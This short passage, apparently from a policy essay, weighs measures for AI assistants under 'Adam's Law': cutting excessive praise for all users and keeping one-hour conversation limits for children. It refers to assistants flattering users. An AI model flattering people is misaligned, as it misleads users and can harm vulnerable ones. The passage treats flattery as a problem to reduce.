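Some measures burden users much more than others. Removing excessive praise probably does most users little harm, so the example supports doing it for everyone. A one-hour limit on conversations would burden an adult using an assistant for work much more, so it makes more sense to apply it only to people at particular risk. Under Adam's Law, a company that determines its users' ages could keep the time limits for children and reduce flattery for everyone.
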